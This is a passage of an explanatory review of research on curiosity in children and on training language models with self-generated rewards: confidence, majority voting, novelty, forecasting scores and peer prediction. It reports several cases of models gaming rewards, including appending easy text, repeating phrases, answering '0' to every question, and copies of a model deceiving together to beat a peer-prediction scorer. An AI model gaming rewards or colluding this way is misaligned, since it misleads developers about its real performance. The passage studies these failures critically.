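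They also trained two kinds of curious AI agent, one rewarded for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory and the other for reaching a wide variety of states. Adults beat both on every measure of exploration, such as how much of the map they covered and how many of the game's achievements they unlocked. The agents needed more than 100 times as much play to reach similar results. A third kind of agent, trained with a reward that a designer had fitted to the game (staying healthy and unlocking achievements), did better than the curious ones on most measures.

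Lidayan and colleagues then calculated each player's entropy (the variety of situations the player reached), empowerment and information gain. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not reliably associated with success. By contrast, an earlier version of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023), had reported that information-theoretic measures were consistently associated with successful exploration.

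The negative result is weak evidence about information gain as a reward, because the 2025 study measured information gain only roughly. It counted how often a player had tried each action in each situation, giving each repeat less weight. The first attempt counts for about seven times as much as the tenth, even if the player already knows that the action will do nothing. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player could therefore score highly by pressing every button everywhere.

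The positive results are partly due to how the researchers defined a situation. They defined it by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Many achievements consist of collecting or making something, so a player who unlocks them automatically reaches more kinds of situation. This raises entropy and can raise measured empowerment, whether or not the player cares about variety or control.

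Children often talked to themselves as they played. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced more goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked many more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that good explorers soon pursue their own goals. About three quarters of the children had played Minecraft before, so they already had some idea of which goals were worth setting.

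One player said "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". In Crafter, a player who dies sees a "Game Over" screen and then starts again in a new world.

### What children get from other people

Outside a game, other people keep such experiments from being fatal. They also supply much of what a child learns.

In the lever and bead experiments, the experimenter was out of the child's sight, and in the hole-in-the-wall experiments, parents sat silently behind their infants. The children were apparently not exploring for immediate praise, which is good evidence that curiosity can drive behaviour for a minute or so without approval. But an adult had chosen each toy, made sure it was safe and shown the child what it did. Cohen and colleagues gave their agent Mentee a human mentor for similar reasons.

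Children also treat other people's reactions as evidence. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it, with or without surprise, before showing it to the infant. When she looked unsurprised, infants stared longer at an improbable colour than at a probable one, as they normally do. When she looked surprised, this difference disappeared or even reversed, as though they now expected the improbable colour. The infants were using her expression to predict the ball, which they could do without wanting to please her. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to use people's statements similarly, as evidence about what is true.

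Children's copying fits the view of children as scientists less well. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps were useless, which was obvious when the box was transparent. The chimpanzees then tended to skip these steps, while the children mostly copied them. Lyons, Young and Keil found in 2007 that children kept copying pointless actions even after an adult had told them to leave out anything silly.

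Psychologists call this over-imitation and disagree about its cause. A child may reason that adults usually have a purpose, so a step that looks useless probably matters. That is a fair inference about an unfamiliar object, though it is sometimes wrong. She may also want to do things as the people around her do, which is closer to seeking approval. Either way, a child who copies every step learns far more of her culture than she could discover for herself, including some of its mistakes.

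Teaching can also reduce exploration. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that when an adult deliberately taught preschoolers one use of a toy, the children concentrated on that use. Children who saw the same use without a lesson explored the toy more widely. Presumably the taught children took the lesson to mean that there was nothing else worth finding.

Adults also shape behaviour directly, with smiles and scolding, but it is difficult to explain why the behaviour continues once the adult has left the room. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) explored one answer with simulated learners. A learner moved around a small grid and lost 0.045 points for each step forward, while a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. The learner could then only lose points by stepping forward, and it soon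 stopped going to the square.

A second kind of learner also trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, it rewarded itself according to that model and kept performing as well as if the caregiver had stayed. The researchers also taught learners to move a boulder out of another agent's way. These learners stopped helping when the caregiver left, unless they had an internal model of the caregiver's approval.

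Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this model to the reward model in RLHF, and it can fail in a similar way. When they trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner moved in loops that earned reward from the internal model but reached the square less and less often. So an agent's internal reward can still be a copy of someone's approval, with errors introduced by the copying.

The simulation shows that internalised approval could sustain good behaviour, but not that it does so in children. The learner's concern for the other agent came entirely from the caregiver's rewards, whereas children may start with some concern of their own. The researchers also did not test a curiosity reward in place of the caregiver's. They note that cultures disagree about whether to encourage curiosity in children as a virtue or discourage it as a vice, so a child's curiosity may depend partly on approval.

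### Caregiving as a model for alignment

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who worked on both the star machines and the Crafter study, thinks AI developers should learn from people who raise children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that humans have always had an alignment problem, because each generation has to produce intelligent, independent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers manage this by passing on what earlier generations learned, while giving children a protected place to experiment and form their own goals.

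Gopnik contrasts care with a contract, in which each side trades off its interests against the other's. A father's interests expand to include those of his helpless infant, so he does not bargain with the child. She also rejects an AI that simply does as it is told, because people are often unsure what they want and an intelligent system should be able to notice that the world has changed and its goals should change too.

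This is a more realistic account of childhood than one that relies on curiosity alone, but it is hard to turn into a training method. Gopnik doesn't say what an AI should be rewarded for, or how a developer would know when to stop supervising it. Parents also start with advantages that developers lack. A child usually wants her parents' affection without being trained to want it, and she stays small and weak for years while she learns which experiments hurt people. A capable AI might have neither trait. A company can also run many copies of an AI that has rejected its developers' values, while a teenager who rejects her parents' values is only one person.

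In childhood, curiosity works alongside approval, copying and protection, and no ethical experiment could remove those three to see what curiosity would do alone. Children's curiosity is real enough to be worth imitating in a machine, and it often looks more like a search for information than for surprise. But the evidence that it leads to decent behaviour comes from children whom other people were also teaching to behave decently.

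Experiments with children also provide little evidence so far about whether curiosity would prevent sycophancy, because the adults in all these studies of exploration had no stake in what the child found. A useful experiment would have an adult wrongly say which lever moves the duck, then stay in the room while the child had a chance to find out. Researchers could then see whether the child tested the levers anyway and what she told the adult afterwards.

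## Language models rewarded for their own confidence or novelty

In 2025 several groups trained language models with reinforcement learning that used neither human approval nor an answer key. They gave a model questions, mostly in mathematics, and had it write several answers to each. A program scored the answers using only the model's own output. A reinforcement learning algorithm then made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely. The models had already learned from human writing before this stage, and some had also been trained on human approval.

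### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards confidence. Its reward is

self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p) over the words of the answer

where p is the model's probability distribution over the next word and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. If the model has no idea what comes next, p equals U and the score is zero.

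Suppose the vocabulary has only four words. If the model gives one of them a 70% probability and the others 10% each, the score for that position is 0.62 bits. If it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each, the score is 3 bits. The score is the same whichever word gets the 97%, and whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

Zhao and colleagues had reason to expect this to work anyway, because language models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar questions, so their confident answers are more often right. Rewarding confidence might therefore favour habits that lead to right answers, such as working in explicit steps.

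Majority voting rewards agreement between answers instead. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version in which the model answers each question 64 times and a program finds the most common final answer. Every answer that matches it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, regardless of the working.

### Five wrong answers out of eight

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The correct answer is 15. The program takes 12 as the answer, so each 12 earns 1 and the other three answers, including the two correct ones, earn 0. The average reward is 0.625. After the usual rescaling, the algorithm raises the probability of each 12 with a weight of 0.77 and lowers the probability of each of the other three with a weight of 1.29.

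If the eight answers reflect the model's actual probabilities, we can calculate the effect of repeated training. As in approval training, the exact solution multiplies the probability of a rewarded answer by e^(1/τ) before rescaling. Here τ is the weight of the penalty for drift, so a heavier penalty means a smaller change. With τ = 1 and each round starting from the model the last one produced, the probabilities change as follows.

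| Final answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 62.5% | 81.9% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| 15 (correct) | 25% | 12% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 9 (wrong) | 12.5% | 6% | 2.5% | 1% |

A single update in real training moves the model in the same direction, but less far. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the most common answer's probability approaches 100%, as long as it stays the most common and each update raises its share. The damage would also be hard to undo. Eight attempts have a 90% chance of including the correct answer at the start but only a 14% chance after three rounds, so a developer who later obtained an answer key would rarely find a correct attempt to reward.

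If the five matching answers had been correct, the same arithmetic would have raised the model's accuracy from 62.5% to 97.1%. The result depends on whether the model's most common answer was right before training. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this answer is often wrong on hard problems, and that voting discards the information in the minority answers.

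If the correct answer is the model's most common one overall but loses a vote among eight samples by chance, a vote among 64 will usually correct the error. But more samples make a wrong answer more likely to win if it is the most common one overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a developer generally needs outside information to detect that the most common answer is wrong. Their own method addresses only errors caused by chance, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking answers with tools can overturn a common wrong answer, but then the reward no longer comes from the model alone.

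### The gains of 2025

Zhao and colleagues got impressive early results when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model with about 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared self-certainty as a reward with majority voting and with ordinary training on the correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority voting | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
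| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% |

In mathematics, models trained with either reward scored close to those trained with the answer key. Models trained on self-certainty did best on the two coding tests, which none of the models had trained for. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the self-certainty models often reasoned in ordinary language before answering, even when the instructions asked for a different format.

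Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. A model from the company Mistral fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

The gains came from more than giving the most common answer more often. Before training by majority vote, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of one set of competition problems, according to He and colleagues. After training, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. This may be partly because training on one problem changes the answers to others. When they trained a small model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong, it began to answer two unrelated problems correctly.

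The models' reasoning improved less than their scores did. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, with only a small gain in reasoning. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

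### When the gains collapse

Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, testing three confidence rewards on Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, each an update on 128 problems, and then fell, in some cases below its starting level. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. Models often use these words when reconsidering their reasoning, and tend to use them when uncertain, so a reward for confidence discourages them. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, whose accuracy kept improving.

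Experiments by He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, using majority voting as the reward worked as well as training on the correct answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept climbing. Changing the training settings altered the timing of this decline but almost never prevented it. Even the most stable combination of settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

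To see why, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. So a confidence reward helps when a model is already more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, and does harm otherwise.

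The size of the training set also mattered. With 128 problems or fewer, the model remained stable for 600 steps, while with 512 or more it collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much in general. In one test they trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers but still improved on other tests. The method is therefore reasonably safe for adapting a model to a small set of questions, as Zuo and colleagues did, but it gives no way to keep improving a model on more and more data.

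*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-certainty and majority voting on a wider range of models and subjects, with 1,024 training problems each time. Self-certainty collapsed in every setting. In mathematics, it lasted longest on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on roughly a trillion extra words of mathematical text, but still failed after about 200 steps. Majority voting worked on that model in both mathematics and science, but failed on the others, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose reward rose as its accuracy in mathematics fell.

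The two 2026 studies disagree about self-certainty, which was among the slowest rewards to degrade in He and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately, while Rahman and colleagues mostly kept one set of settings, which may explain the difference. The studies also used different models and problems. Neither study supports using self-certainty for long training runs.

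Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work on a small Llama model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with detailed reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the correct answer. Training it on extra mathematical text before that helped further. But this method still needs an answer key at an earlier stage, and a developer would need something similar for each subject in which the model was weak.

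All these models are small by current standards. Zuo and colleagues reported that larger models gained more from majority voting, but He and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed sooner than a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and saw the same pattern in two Llama-based models. Making a model larger therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent collapse.

### Why confidence is close to the opposite of curiosity

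A curious agent earns reward by encountering something unfamiliar, whereas a model trained with a confidence reward earns less when it is uncertain. One of the rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average of log p over the words the model writes, where p is the probability the model assigns to each word. Surprise is defined as −log p, so this reward is the negative of the model's average surprise over its own text.

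A proper scoring rule also penalises a model for giving low probability to a text, but somebody else wrote that text. When a model is rewarded for confidence in its own text, it can raise its score by writing something more predictable.

In the example of the eight answers, the model's uncertainty about the final answer falls from 1.3 bits to 0.2 bits over three rounds. A curious agent could also end up with little uncertainty, but it would do so by finding something out. This model observed nothing except its own guesses, and it became almost certain of a wrong answer.

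Rewarding confidence and rewarding information gain can encourage the same behaviour for a while. A model rewarded for confidence may look for evidence, and Intuitor's models did write longer and more careful reasoning. But when evidence would make the model less certain, a confidence reward discourages looking at it, even though an information-gain reward would still encourage it. Discouraging this is a serious fault in a chatbot, because many good answers begin by admitting doubt.

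### Novelty added to human approval

A method closer to curiosity addresses a different weakness of approval training, which makes a chatbot's answers more alike. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a reward for novelty to the usual one:

reward = reward model's score − drift penalty + η × prediction error

The weight of the novelty reward is set by η. As the chatbot writes, a small network uses the text so far and the next word to predict how a language model will represent the extended text internally. The network's prediction error is the novelty reward. The network keeps training, so word choices the chatbot makes often soon earn no reward. The reward applies only when the chatbot picks a word other than its most likely one, which happens about 20% of the time.

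The researchers, from the Chinese company Baidu, tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and on two tasks, summarising online posts and following instructions. They measured variety by generating ten answers to the same prompt and calculating what share of the word sequences were distinct. Variety rose in all eight comparisons, by 9% to 40%. The reward model's scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.16, so there was almost no loss of predicted approval. For Gemma-2B, a Google model, the share of distinct sequences in summaries rose from 0.21 to 0.28. It had been 0.40 before approval training, so the novelty reward recovered a little over a third of the loss.

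This method supplements approval because novelty doesn't measure quality. A chatbot rewarded only for hard-to-predict text could score well with strange combinations of words. The drift penalty and the reward model keep the answers sensible. When Sun, Chai and colleagues extended the novelty reward to every word, summaries from Gemma-2B were no more varied than with the 20% version, and the reward model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. They also had to give novelty a very small weight, because its raw values were much larger than the approval scores.

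This curiosity is also narrow, because the chatbot explores different ways of wording an answer and learns nothing new about the subject or the user. If the reward model favours agreement, training still rewards flattery, and the chatbot may flatter in more varied language. The paper reports no test of sycophancy.

### Gaming without a human rater

Confidence rewards don't depend on human approval, but models still find ways to raise the score without answering better. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a fixed copy of the original model to measure confidence. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to each answer. The copy gave this easy extra text a high confidence score, and accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this in their experiments, but the later studies show that training can still collapse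 in longer runs.

How a model games a confidence reward depends on the formula. One reward in the study by He and colleagues multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Two other rewards average over the words instead. Repeating a phrase makes each further repetition easier to predict, which raises the average, and models trained on these rewards filled their answers with repetition.

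Majority voting has an even simpler loophole. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and by step 846 it was giving "0" as its final answer to every question. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its working, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. The model had made agreement certain by giving an answer that didn't depend on the question, much like the agent that programs its delusion box to show something easy to predict.

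The reward reaches its maximum just as the answers become useless, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Rewards tied to real outcomes or to other models' answers are attempts to restore some of that independence. Rewards for confidence or agreement also don't measure harm, so a dangerous answer gets the same reward as a safe one if the model gives it just as consistently.

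Majority voting can entrench flattery learned in earlier approval training, although it adds no new incentive to please users. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and a model trained on human approval agrees with it in five answers out of eight. Majority voting will treat agreement as correct, and by the same arithmetic as before, three rounds will raise it from 62.5% to 97.1%. If the model had instead agreed three times and given the same correction five times, agreement would fall from 37.5% to about 3%. None of these experiments tested this, because their training questions were mathematics, science and logic problems that didn't include a user's opinion.

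## Language models rewarded for accurate predictions

A model can become more confident, or give more consistent answers, without getting closer to the truth. Events in the world are harder for it to manipulate. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, anyone can check in July whether it passed, and neither the user's hopes nor the model's confidence affects the answer.

### Scoring a stated probability

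A scoring rule S turns a forecast into a reward once the outcome is known. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, state the condition under which only an honest report does best, which makes the rule strictly proper. Whatever the true probabilities q and the reported probabilities p,

average of S(q, outcome) ≥ average of S(p, outcome)

where the outcomes occur with probabilities q, and the two sides are equal only if p = q.

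Forecasters mostly use the Brier score, a penalty of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model believes that the bill has a 70% chance. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If it hedges and reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If it reports 1, it has a 30% chance of the maximum penalty of 1, so its expected penalty is 0.30. For any belief b and report p,

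expected penalty = b × (1 − b) + (p − b)²

The first term comes from the model's uncertainty, which it can reduce only by finding better evidence. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and only an honest report makes it zero.

Suppose the user is certain that the bill will pass and wants the model to agree. Approval training may reward the model for reporting 1, but under the Brier score that report raises its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. If the user's opinion is evidence, for example because the user works for the senator with the deciding vote, the model should still change its belief and its report.

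This protection covers only the forecast probability. If people also rate the text around it, a chatbot can report 70% and still flatter the user's political judgment in the text to get a better rating. The Brier score also doesn't account for harm, so an accurate forecast that a poison would work scores as well as an equally accurate forecast of rain.

### Training on prediction markets

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date when it was still open and collected news headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model read the question and the headlines, reasoned about them and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier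 score. A larger run added about 100,000 software-generated questions. The events were already over, so the model could not improve its score by influencing them.

They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. The table also gives each forecaster's calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities differ from how often the events happen. Lower is better in both columns. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

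| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market, and the trained model beat o1, which was probably much larger. In a simulation, the trained model bet on every test question and made $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced close to even. On questions with a clear market favorite, betting against the market worked no better than chance.

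Turtel and colleagues had trouble with overconfidence when they trained a model with a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described this as very unlikely and gave a probability of 0. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme. But some answers then turned into gibberish or mixed Chinese and English, so the researchers penalized both.

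Ye and colleagues explain why the division causes trouble. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 85% in half its attempts and 95% in the other half. If the event happens, the penalties for the two forecasts differ by 0.02. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.18, so that outcome should affect the model nine times as much. Dividing by the spread makes the two effects equally strong. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then moves the forecasts towards about 98.8% instead of 90%. As the forecasts rise, the target rises too, and they drift towards certainty. So a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the rest of the training keeps its rewards in proportion.

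Open-ended questions have another loophole, because the model chooses the answer as well as its confidence. It can get a perfect Brier score by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and giving it zero confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on this score alone that answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

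The combination works because a model that has probability c of being right minimizes its expected Brier penalty, at c(1 − c), by stating c as its confidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, so the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c². This increases with c, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves a general version of this result for bounded scoring rules.

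The logarithmic rule is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this brings the loophole back. With natural logarithms, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense with zero confidence scores 0. The model would have to be more than about 65% sure of an answer for it to score better than nonsense on average.

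### How good AI forecasters are now

o1 is long out of date, and the best AI forecasters have since almost caught up with the best people. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus competed as a team against the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

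The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, which provides human forecasts to clients, disputes it in *Not So Fast*, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. That is a fair criticism of a test that supplies such prices. Good Judgment also pointed to the large lead professionals had held in Metaculus's contests, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

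These contests compare finished systems, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from training on outcomes rather than from better models in general. Turtel and colleagues compared one model before and after training, which is better evidence of the training's effect, though the model was small.

### Rewarding useful searches

Turtel and colleagues chose the headlines for their model, while Ye and colleagues let a larger one, GLM-4.5-Air, search a news archive itself. They trained it on 1,028 events whose outcomes were already known. For most events, it made forecasts as of several dates, each time seeing only articles published by then. On later events, its most likely outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so the numbers are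 higher; giving every outcome equal probability would score 0.771. The model got better both at searching and at using what it found.

The formula for the expected penalty shows why rewarding accuracy encourages searching. A model that assigns a claim a 70% probability expects a penalty of 0.21. Suppose a search has a two-thirds chance of raising that probability to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%. Searching would reduce the expected penalty to 0.085, so it is worthwhile even though it might make the model less confident in the claim.

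An agent trained this way has some of the drive to investigate that Bengio wants to keep out of Scientist AI. This drive is harmless when the agent can only search a frozen news archive, but with more powerful tools the agent might seek a bigger laboratory for the same reason a curious AI would.

A score given only at the end doesn't show which of a model's searches helped. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reward each search separately. One of their questions is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. The first search identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and the second finds that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The first search deserves some credit even though it doesn't answer the question.

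To measure a search's value, a program has the model answer the question several times with the retrieved text and several times without it, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The obvious reward would be the fall in uncertainty across these groups. Hu and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose the model is split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one, and a misleading page leaves it 90% sure of the wrong one. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it would earn 0.53 bits for being misled. They use this instead:

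reward = log P(correct answer, with the text) − log P(correct answer, without it)

The misleading page now gets a reward of log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about −2.3 bits. The fix works only because the developer already knows the correct answer. Hu and colleagues call this reward information gain, but it is not intrinsic, because a program can't compute it from the model's beliefs alone. After training, the model can search for answers that nobody has given it, but the training itself required known answers.

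They added this search reward to an ordinary one for correct final answers and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 29.9% without the search reward to 34.6% with it at a weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, accuracy was 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. All five results beat training without the search reward, but 34.6% is the best of them, and accuracy rises and falls irregularly as the weight increases, which suggests that chance can shift the average by a point or two.

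### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Many questions have no answer key, and no event will settle them soon. Economists can score people's answers to some of these questions by comparing the answers with one another, a method called peer prediction.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen's slides on the method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* introduce it with a riddle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it turn? Most people say three, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is four, because going round the large circle adds a turn. The question appeared in an American college entrance exam in 1982, and whoever set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can easily guess that others will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. The better-informed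 person can therefore predict the others more easily than they can predict her, and an observer who knows no geometry can use this difference to help judge who is better informed.

The version in the full paper, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, needs at least two models that answer questions and a third that makes predictions, which they call the expert. Call the first two Alice and Bob. The expert sees some of their answers to earlier questions, then a new question, and a program records the probability it gives to Bob's actual answer. The program does this once with Alice's answer in view and once without it:

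Alice's score = log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, she earns about 1.3 bits. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, she loses 1 bit. The models then swap roles. If there are more than two models, the program repeats this for every pair.

Qiu and colleagues prove that no model can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest and they all start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. When everyone is honest, Alice's expected score is the mutual information between her answer and Bob's. She can't increase it by altering her answer, because that adds no information about Bob's. No other stable arrangement gives a higher expected score, but some tie with honesty. For example, the models would all earn the same if every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew.

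Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of shared beliefs is unrealistic. They prove an approximate version of their result for models with different beliefs, provided the group is large and representative, so that a model rarely gains from a lie aimed at one listener.

For their main training experiment, the researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects. The expert model used to score the answers had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs recovered most of its lost accuracy. Having the same small model, or one with 7 billion parameters, judge the answers directly recovered less.

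A weak expert may even be an advantage, because it has to rely on Alice to work out Bob's answer, which a strong expert can often do alone. Alice's honesty therefore matters more when the expert is weak. In one comparison, peer prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A developer would therefore have to test each expert on questions with known answers before trusting it on others.

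The repair restored knowledge that the model had before the researchers damaged it. Training undamaged models the same way seemed to change them little, so there is no evidence yet that peer prediction would make a normal chatbot more truthful.

### When the models share an error or collude

Majority voting taught a model to answer "0" to every question, a failure that peer prediction avoids. An expert that had seen Bob answer "0" every time would predict another "0" without Alice's help, so she would score zero.

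The method protects less well against errors that models share. "Honest" in the theorem means reporting what one believes, so if every model believes that the circle turns three times, they can all be honest and wrong, and the score won't reveal the error. A single model that answered "four" would be rewarded only if the expert had learned that this answer tends to occur when other models answer "three". A small expert may not have learned this. Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share many mistakes.

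A discovery can go unrewarded too. If Alice knows something unconnected to anything the others know, reporting it doesn't help anyone predict them, so she has no incentive to mention it. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but call both "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

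Their theorems cover only the case where one model lies and the others are honest. To test larger groups of liars, they used four copies of Llama and an expert with 7 billion parameters. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually scored higher even when they were in the minority, though the results were mixed when three of the four copies lied.

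These copies followed instructions to deceive and had not planned together. Capable models that did plan could choose their false answers by a rule too complicated for the expert to work out. Alice's answer would then be very useful for predicting Bob's, and both false answers would score highly.

The method's usefulness also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across categories of question, and found correlations of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the scores were a good guide to accuracy in mathematics and biology, where developers often have answer keys already. They were useless in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

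### Training on one kind of truth-seeking at a time

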